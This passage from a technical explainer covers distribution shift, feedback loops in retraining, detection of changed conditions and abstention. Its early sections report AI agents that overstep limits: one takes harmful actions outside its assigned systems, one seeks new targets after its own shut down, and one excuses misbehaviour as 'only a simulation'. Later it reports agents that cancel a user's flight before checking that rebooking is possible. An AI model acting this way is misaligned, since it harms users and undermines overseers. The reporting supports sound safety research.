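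Singh's training experiment is better evidence for this explanation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 8,000 tasks. The first version trained only on ordinary tasks, while AGNI had changed half of the tasks for the second. Both did about equally well on new ordinary tasks, at 57% and 56%, but on new changed tasks the first succeeded 11% of the time and the second 28%. Both had the same amount of training, so the changed tasks must have made the difference. However, AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what kinds of changes to expect. On a harder set of tasks from another source, success rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

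It's also easy to train the wrong behaviour. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues had the model label the purpose of each command. After a failure, the model got extra reward for trying new fixes if it had first labelled a command as diagnosis or revision. It used those labels 88% of the time after failures, up from 32%, but its success on changed tasks fell from 38% to 25%. The reward didn't depend on whether the diagnosis was correct. Engländer's team tried three other kinds of training, including one in which files disappeared and came back during a task. None made agents more likely to use the planted solutions.

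Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that isn't sure whether something is real may have learned to assume that it isn't. That assumption would usually have been right in training. But the company found that only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes involved the model excusing bad behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation, and this became less common as training went on. The company didn't identify any one root cause.

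Agents may also ignore evidence because they tend to continue whatever they have been doing. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5, shortly before harmful actions, to interact only with the systems named in its task. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

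This resembles self-conditioning, where a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely, except that here the model's earlier actions may have weakened an instruction. But the reminder was also further back in the context each time, and the test didn't include a version with neutral text in between, so any text might have had the same effect.

The last explanation is pressure to finish the task. An internal research model at Anthropic went looking for other targets after its assigned one shut down. In reruns where an added instruction let it end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it always quit within four turns of discovering the shutdown. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times before and during its own incident, but the quit command didn't work. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more environments designed to teach appropriate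 limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. This version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Pressure to finish can explain why an agent would dismiss evidence that it should stop, but it can't explain why agents usually didn't open planted files containing the answer, since opening them would have helped them finish. That failure fits better with training in which unexpected information was seldom useful.

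## Why can retraining on deployment data leave a wrong model in place?

Even when a system doesn't correct itself during a run, its developers can retrain it on data collected from its use. Retraining removes a mistake only if the new data could have contradicted it. Often the data couldn't have, because the model's decisions affect which outcomes get recorded or how people behave, and sometimes because the model produced the data itself.

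### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. This problem, called *selective labels*, also affects bail decisions, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can see what the defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation.

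Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender every month. Its model predicts a 95% chance of repayment for 600 of them and a 50% chance for the other 400. The lender needs an 80% repayment rate to break even, so it refuses the 400. But the local economy has improved since the training data were collected, and 85% of the refused applicants would now repay (a concept shift). The accepted applicants repay 95% of the time, as predicted, so the lender measures a calibration error of zero. The error across all applicants is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A year of lending adds 7,200 records, none from the group that the model gets wrong.

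Retraining would correct the opposite mistake. If the model gave a 95% chance of repayment to people who repay only half the time, the lender would make the loans and soon record the defaults. Retraining therefore tends to remove mistaken approvals but keep mistaken refusals.

Testing a credit model on accepted applicants also leaves out the rejected ones. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, researchers have found that such tests systematically misrepresent the model's accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

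Lenders often try to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight the accepted applicants or extrapolate from them. Reweighting can't help if the lender accepted nobody from the group in question, for the same reason it can't correct covariate shift for inputs that never occurred in training. Extrapolation assumes that refused applicants would behave like accepted applicants with similar records, which the lender can't test with its own data.

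*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. It proposes adding labels for cases on which human experts consistently agree. The method could work well where the experts have good reasons, but if every loan officer has the same unfounded suspicion of a group, it adds that suspicion to the training data.

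### Patrols and recorded crime

Police records have a similar gap when officers find crime only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analysed this with urn models. In the standard urn model, someone draws a coloured ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour.

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but past records happen to show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Each day the police send one patrol to one district. The patrol records one crime wherever it goes, and nobody records crime in the other district.

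If the police choose a district at random in proportion to its a or b recorded crimes, A's expected share after the next patrol is

[a/(a + b)] · (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) + [b/(a + b)] · a/(a + b + 1) = a/(a + b)

The expected share therefore stays at 60% no matter how long the police continue. Chance moves the actual share up or down in any one run, but in about 95% of runs it settles within 10 percentage points of 60%.

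After 10,000 patrols, the records would show about 6,000 new crimes in A and 4,000 in B. A statistician who treated them as a random sample of all crime would estimate A's share at 60%, give or take 1 point. The original 100 records would have given 60%, give or take 10 points. The true share is 50%, so the extra data would make a wrong estimate look much more certain. The model would also pass a test on new data, since it predicts that 60% of new records will come from A and about 60% do.

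If the police always patrol the district with the higher count, every patrol goes to A. After n patrols, A's share is (60 + n)/(100 + n), which is 80% after 100 patrols, 96% after 900, and approaches 100% as n grows.

Dividing recorded crimes by patrols would reveal the mistake under the proportional rule, because both districts yield one crime per patrol. This wouldn't work under the other rule, because district B has no new patrols to divide by. Ensign and colleagues propose remedies that police could apply without changing the prediction software. Real departments also receive reports from residents, which depend less on where officers patrol, so the effect is probably weaker than in this example.

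### When predictions change behaviour

In the lending and patrol examples, the model affects the records but not the applicants or the crimes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that change what they predict. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

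PR(θ) = E[l(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining doesn't minimise this directly. It takes the data produced under the current model, θₜ, and finds the parameters that would have done best on them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[l(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. Such a model may not exist. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be jammed, from 0 (clear) to 1 (jammed). If its prediction is below ½, drivers take the road and jam it. Otherwise they avoid it. If the app starts by predicting 1, the road stays clear and retraining changes the prediction to 0. Drivers then jam the road, retraining changes the prediction back to 1, and the cycle repeats. With squared loss, each of these predictions has a loss of 1, while a constant prediction of ½ would have a loss of ¼. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example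 with the same cycle.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining does settle. It uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The loss must curve upwards in θ by at least γ, so that each data set has one clear best model, and its slope must change by at most β when the data or the parameters move by one unit. Repeated retraining then converges to a single stable model if

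ε < γ/β

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about 1,000. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any assumption fails. Neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

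A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce much better data. Suppose a bus company uses a model to set its level of service θ, where 1 is a full timetable. Passenger demand z depends on the service and settles at 0.75θ. The value of the service is zθ − θ²/2, and the loss is its negative. Here γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so the condition holds. Retraining treats last year's demand as fixed, and the best service for a fixed demand z is θ = z.

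| Round | Service | Value predicted from last year's demand | Value after passengers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | – | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.089 | 0.044 |

In every round the company expects the cut to bring a small improvement, but the value falls by almost half because passengers leave. Retraining converges to no service, which has a value of zero and is the worst possible outcome, even though the full timetable was the best one.

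The mathematics comes from a constructed example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), where the stable model is the worst one whenever ε is greater than γ/(2β). Retraining converges to the stable model when ε is less than γ/β, so for any ε between these two values it reliably finds the worst model. When the data respond only weakly to the model, stable models are close to the best ones. The risk in practice therefore depends on how strongly people react to the particular system, and the company would have to vary its timetable to find out.

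The proportional patrol rule lies exactly on the boundary. If the police retrained only on new records, a predicted share of 60% would produce a recorded share of 60%, and 70% would produce 70%. Every share is then stable, so retraining does not tend to move the prediction towards the true share.

### Training on generated data

The output of a model that generates text or images can also become training data for its successors, because people publish it and developers collect it. This output follows the model's own distribution, so it can differ from the model's predictions only by chance. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on the output of the one before, and called the resulting degradation *model collapse*. As Dey and Donoho (2024) recount in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, this work alerted researchers that repeated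 training on synthetic data alone eventually ruins a model.

The simplest case is a bell curve. Someone fits its mean and variance to n real measurements, draws n new values from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n, and each generation repeats the reduction. After t fits the expected variance is

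(1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ²

where σ² is the true variance. With n = 100, it falls to 37% of the true value after 100 generations and below 1% after 500. Meanwhile the mean drifts away from the truth. The last curve is therefore narrow and in the wrong place, so it gives high probability to values that may be rare in reality and almost none to many ordinary ones.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers usually keep their old data. They argue that training each new model on the original real data and all the synthetic data produced since prevents collapse rather than just delaying it.

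The error in the mean shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose the variance is known, and each batch has n values. If each model trains only on the latest batch, every batch adds the same amount of random error, so after k batches the expected squared error is kσ²/n. If the model trains on everything, batch k makes up only 1/k of the data, and the expected squared error is

(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

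The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), the number in Dey and Donoho's title. The table shows the expected squared error as a multiple of σ²/n, the error from the first real batch alone.

| Batches | Latest batch only | All batches, only the first real | All batches, all real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Papers on model collapse seem to disagree about whether keeping real data prevents it, partly because they define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares training on a mixture of real and synthetic data with training on the same total amount of real data, and concludes that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to nothing. By that standard, accumulation fails badly in the example, since its error after 100 batches is 163 times as large as with real data throughout. But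 the error also stops growing, which is what Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean by avoiding collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the real share of accumulated data falls towards zero, so a fixed share of real data isn't necessary to keep errors bounded.

A later paper, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), proves that accumulating data prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models fitted by maximum likelihood, but that some models collapse severely even when all the data are kept. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives a lower bound for a Gaussian setting that retains no real data, in which the damage initially grows with the square of the number of generations. In the calculation above, the typical error in the mean grows only with the square root of that number, so the faster rate is unlikely to hold in general.

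Accumulating synthetic data alongside the original real data does not correct a model's existing errors. If the original data was unrepresentative, later synthetic batches reproduce its errors, and if the world has changed since it was collected, they reflect outdated conditions. Correcting the model requires new data from outside it, because keeping the original data only stops the model from drifting further from the truth.

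### Waymo's school bus repairs

Developers who repair software by means other than retraining also face the question of whether new evidence can reveal a remaining fault. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. On 17 October, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report of one such case. It judged that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

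Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software already included features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. If this account is right, the features failed because Waymo's own update to another part of the system caused a small distribution shift in their input.

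Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The fix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over keeping out of its way. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin Independent School District counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because installation took until 17 November.

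That explanation can't apply to a case from 12 January 2026, which differs from the failure in the recall report because the car stopped and asked for help. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If a developer saved such an answer as a training label, retraining could teach the mistake to later versions, though neither report indicates that Waymo did this.

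In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months and more incidents could occur over a longer period afterwards even at a lower rate.

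To compare the rates, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this figure, but the public documents don't include it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the number of incidents is also confidential. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

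The documents therefore show that violations continued after the fix, but not why. Waymo attributes one fault to the prediction change, but there may have been others. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any that happened before the August release would need a different explanation. The recall report doesn't mention training data or say whether Waymo retrained any model, so the case can't show that retraining on deployment data failed. It does show the value of a record that the company doesn't control, since cameras on the buses filmed the cars, including the one whose remote assistant had answered that there was no active school bus.

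### What makes a loop corrective

The lender in the earlier example could find its mistake by exploring, which means sometimes acting against the model's prediction to see what happens. Suppose that each month it approves a random 5% of the 400 applicants it would otherwise refuse, or 20 people. If the model's predicted repayment rate of 50% were right, about 50 of the 100 people approved this way over five months would repay, give or take 10, but about 85 do.

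A repaid loan earns this lender 1 unit and a default costs it 4, so it needs an 80% repayment rate to break even. The experiment would have lost about 150 units if the model had been right about the refused applicants. Because the model was wrong, lending to all 400 earns about 100 units a month from then on. The lender has to choose whom to approve at random, because approving only the most promising refused applicants would reveal little about the others. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes collecting data by exploration for such problems.

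Exploration is unacceptable in some settings. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to improve a data set. But judges differ in how often they grant bail, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences. If chance largely decides which judge hears a case, the more lenient judges' records include outcomes for some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, though not for those whom every judge would detain.

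The outcome also has to come from a source that the model doesn't influence. The sepsis alerts described earlier, for example, may have influenced the records that researchers used to check them. For patrols, a survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime would give a count that doesn't depend on where officers went.

Even accurate, independent outcomes can arrive too late. A lender that offers three-year loans and retrains every month will have retrained about 36 times before the first of those loans ends. Early results can also mislead, because defaults become known sooner than full repayments. Suppose that, out of 100 borrowers, five default in each of the three years and the other 85 finish paying at the end of the third. After one year the lender knows the final outcome of only five loans, all of them defaults. A model retrained on completed loans alone would learn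 that everyone defaults. The lender can avoid this by predicting something it can observe for every loan at the same age, such as default within the first year, but that model would miss the ten borrowers who default later.

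## Can a deployed system detect that its conditions have changed?

A deployed system can often detect that its inputs have changed, but it can't determine from the inputs alone whether the right answers have changed too. Determining that requires either true outcomes or an assumption about the kind of shift. Detection is useful only if somebody can act on it. A system that refuses unfamiliar cases avoids some errors, but it also withholds some correct answers and leaves a person to handle every case it refuses.

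### Two worlds with the same inputs

A change in P(x), the frequency of each input, shows up in unlabelled data. In the flu example, half of the clinic's winter patients had a fever. If only 36 of the next 200 have one, the mix of patients has almost certainly changed, and the clinic can detect this without any diagnoses. A change in P(y|x), the right answer for a given input, may not show up in unlabelled data at all.

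To prove this, take a classifier that chooses between two labels, and imagine two worlds, A and B, that contain the same inputs at the same frequencies. Every label that is right in A is wrong in B. If the classifier's accuracy is a in world A, it is 1 − a in world B. A monitoring program that works only from the inputs and the classifier's outputs gets identical data in both worlds, so it produces the same accuracy estimate e in both. Its two errors satisfy

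|e − a| + |e − (1 − a)| ≥ |2a − 1|

so in at least one world the estimate is wrong by |a − ½| or more. If a is 0.95, that is 45 percentage points, and collecting more inputs doesn't reduce it.

Developers can usually rule out the possibility that every correct answer has reversed, but the same argument applies to any smaller group of inputs whose correct answers might have changed. The refused loan applicants described earlier had the same kinds of records as before, although their repayment rate had risen from 50% to 85%.

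*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without restrictions on the classifier, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(y|x). Covariate shift and label shift both meet this condition, as long as deployment brings no inputs or labels that were absent from training. A developer who knows which of the two has occurred can estimate the new accuracy by reweighting the errors on old labelled data.

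It is often impossible to tell from the inputs whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred. Suppose the share of patients with a fever has fallen from 50% to 18%. If this is label shift, and flu now affects only 10% of patients, then half of those with a fever have flu. If it is covariate shift, and fewer feverish patients are coming in but fever indicates flu as reliably as before, then 90% of them do. The temperature readings are consistent with both, so they can't establish whether the model's flu diagnoses are right 50% or 90% of the time.

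### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector rejects any input on which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. *Implementation of a large scale image curation workflow using deep learning framework* (2022) describes a model for labeling eye photographs that disagreed with human graders on 11.7% of 3,004 images. Having a person review every image with a confidence below 0.99, 27.6% of the total, would have cut the error rate to 1.5%. Those roughly 830 reviews would catch about 305 of the 350 errors (87%). The other 525 or so would cover about a fifth of the images the model had labeled correctly.

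This is worthwhile if a review takes a few seconds, but the figures apply only to images like those the researchers used to set the threshold. The same threshold may not help on unfamiliar inputs. For example, it would accept the cat-and-dog classifier's confident answer that the horse is a dog.

A detector can instead measure how far an input is from the training data. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, because moving a photograph slightly to one side changes most of them. Developers therefore usually compare *features*, the numbers a network computes in one of its last layers before it scores the classes. The detector stores the average features μₖ of each class k, and for a new input with features z it computes

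d = minₖ √[(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)]

Σ records how much the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. If 99% of held-back examples have a distance below 6, the developer might set the system to refuse any input above 6. With body measurements as the features, this rule would reject the horse.

The detector can miss a change because the network learned its features to separate the training classes, and those features may leave out whatever is different about a new input. A network that relies on the scanner mark could compute almost the same features for marked scans from both hospitals, and the detector would then find nothing unusual at the second. The detector can also flag inputs that the network labels correctly, such as a cartoon cat that is far from every training photograph.

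### When foreign images look more likely

A more direct approach is to train a second model to estimate P(x) itself, and refuse any input to which it gives a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a model that computes an exact density for each image. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, a collection of pictures of clothes. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension,

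−log₂ p(x) / (number of pixel values)

where a lower number means that the model rates the image as more likely.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models rated the foreign images as more likely than images of the kind they had trained on. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, the difference was about 1.1 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits per image. A filter that rejected low-density images would have accepted the house numbers and rejected photographs of dogs. Two other common types of density model had the same problem, and stopping training early did not prevent it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers.

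*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes generative models' failures to detect out-of-distribution images to the effect of image complexity on likelihood. The models gave simple images the highest likelihoods and complex images the lowest, regardless of what the images showed. Correcting the likelihood for complexity made the models effective detectors.

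A high density also doesn't mean that an input is common. For the coin in the greedy decoding example, which lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly all real sequences have between 570 and 630 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data. This test can reject a sequence of 1,000 heads for being too likely. It detected the foreign images in several of the hard cases, but it can't detect foreign images whose likelihood is typical.

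### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer may care more about the system's current overall accuracy than about individual inputs. The model's average confidence on the new inputs is a good estimate of that accuracy only if the model is still calibrated. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't require the confidence values to be calibrated.

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of 1,000 held-back photographs right. The developer finds the confidence value that separates the lowest 100 from the rest, say 0.72, so that the share of photographs below it equals the error rate. If 250 of 1,000 new, unlabelled photographs fall below 0.72, ATC estimates an error rate of 25%. Garg and colleagues tested the method on many shifted data sets, using the true labels only to check the estimates. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage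 points, for the version of ATC that scores each prediction by how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. Both methods include temperature scaling.

| Test images | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
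| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC works well when the shift makes familiar things harder to recognise, but much less well when new kinds of things appear in deployment. A hospital can't use an estimate that is 18 points out to decide whether a model is safe to use.

Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in a simple task with one true feature and one shortcut. If the classifier gives some positive weight to the true feature, ATC's accuracy estimate stays correct as the shortcut becomes less reliable. The proof assumes that the true feature keeps the same distribution within each class. If that feature's range narrows and the classes become harder to separate, ATC overestimates accuracy. The classifier that uses only the scanner mark gives the true feature no weight, so the proof doesn't cover it. Its confidence is the same at both hospitals, so ATC would miss its drop in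 accuracy.

Another method trains two models with different random seeds and uses their disagreement rate as the estimated error rate. On shifted Amazon reviews, its estimates were off by an average of 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for ATC. Like ensembles, the method fails when the models rely on the same shortcut, because they then rarely disagree and the estimated error rate is close to zero.

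### Adjusting to each outcome

The two-worlds limit does not apply to a system that receives the true outcome after each prediction, because its errors differ between the worlds. *Conformal prediction* uses past outcomes to turn a single prediction into a set of plausible answers. For example, if 90% of a model's recent forecasts of next-day electricity demand were within 50 megawatts of the actual demand, the system reports the new forecast plus or minus 50 megawatts. The true value falls within this range about 90% of the time if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but a distribution shift breaks this condition.

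Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a correction after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the working error level, which is the share of past errors that today's interval is too narrow to cover. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.05, a miss changes the level by 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.045 and a hit changes it by 0.05 × 0.1 = +0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the level is in balance when one outcome in ten is a miss.

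| Day | Working error level | Past errors the interval covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90.0% | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | Miss |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94.0% | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Hit |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98.0% | |

If day 4 had been a miss as well, the level would have fallen to −0.03. Below zero the interval includes every possible value and can't miss, so the level has to rise again. This keeps it between −γ and 1 + γ whatever happens in the world. The sum of all the corrections is therefore limited too, and dividing that sum by γT shows that over T steps

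|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the numbers above, the bound is 19/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 days. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the intervals steadier but raises the bound to 181/T.

They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. It performed well on all of them, and its miss rate over any two-year window stayed within the range that chance would produce. A fixed level of 0.1 clearly failed on some of the stocks, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

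The guarantee requires no assumption about the shift, so it also covers concept shift. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee, because it applies only to the average over the whole stream. A system that gave unlimited intervals on nine days out of ten, and an interval that missed the outcome on the tenth, would also reach 90%. The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. Volatility is known within a day, but the lender described earlier waits years for some outcomes and never sees others.

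### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is treatable if doctors find it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes but only around 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google developed a system that could give a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 Thai clinics.

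The system refused to grade photographs below a certain quality, a sensible precaution for a model trained on high-quality scans. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and some believed the rejected ones showed no disease. In *From Proof of Concept to Production*, Andrew Ng mentions a nurse who couldn't get one clean picture of a retina and wanted a diagnosis from two partial ones. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could cause the patients hardship, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

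A refusal can do more harm than a doubtful answer. Suppose the system rejects the photographs of 200 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, and would have caught 15 of those 20 if it had graded them. If 40% of the referred patients never make the second trip, about 8 people with the disease go undiagnosed, compared with 5 if the system had graded the photographs. The published accounts don't report how accurate the system would have been on the images it rejected, so we can't tell whether its threshold was too strict.

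*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers had eye specialists review images the system refused to grade, together with the patient's records, instead of automatically referring every such patient. This prevented some unnecessary journeys, but it took up the time of the specialists the system was supposed to relieve.

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, report a trial that ran at nine Thai sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while specialists who read the same images caught 84.8%. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, but this figure combines referrals for ungradable images, disease and poor eyesight. The model was accurate in the field, but the researchers warn in their abstract that large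 screening programmes must take clinic conditions and workflows into account.

### Abstention in language models and agents

In language models, refusal is often called abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 data sets, including questions with false premises, missing details or outdated answers. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, the main focus of that training. These June 2025 results may not hold for the newest models.

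A system sometimes detects that something is wrong but doesn't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often don't abstain from answering the unsolvable ones. A better detector would add little in such cases.

An agent also has to abstain at the right moment. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. For example, a file's metadata might date a policy document to 2024 while the official registry lists 2025. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores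 zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Like RadLE 2.0, the radiology test described earlier, the paired score penalises both confident errors and unnecessary refusals but doesn't separate them. Gemini abstained correctly on at least 59.5% of the tasks it should have refused and acted correctly on at least 59.5% of the others, but the score doesn't show how its failures divide between the two kinds of task. Each model attempted each task only once, and a language model helped to grade the answers. The pairs test deliberately planted problems, most of them visible in the instruction or the list of tools before the agent starts, so the scores don't measure how well agents detect a gradual shift.

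Abstention was largely independent of general ability at the tasks, so better performance on ordinary tests won't necessarily improve it. Some agents abstained only after causing harm. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. The final message was accurate, but the user no longer had a flight. If the agents had looked for the new seat before cancelling, they would have found the problem while they could still abstain.

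## Does training a system on its own outputs stop errors from compounding?

Training a system on its own outputs can keep errors from compounding, but only if something supplies good answers for the situations its errors lead to. These can come from a human expert, an automatic score or a stronger model. The training covers only the environments in which the system practises, so it does little to prepare the system for changes in the world. Correcting a system's context during a task can also help, but it can backfire when the error has already changed something outside the context.

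### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

A model that learns from recordings of good driving has no examples of how to return from the verge. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects those examples by letting the learner drive:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy the expert's action in each situation.
2. The learner performs the task, mistakes included, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reached.
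3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier examples and retrains the learner on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

DAgger is designed to lower ε, the learner's average error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The earlier bound, uεT, depends on this rate and on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

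To see where the bound comes from, suppose the learner acts for the first t − 1 steps of a run and the expert acts for the rest. Giving step t to the learner as well changes the action with probability εₜ, the learner's error rate at that step, and so adds at most uεₜ to the expected cost. Turning an all-expert run into an all-learner run takes T such changes, so

extra cost ≤ uε₁ + uε₂ + … + uε_T = uεT

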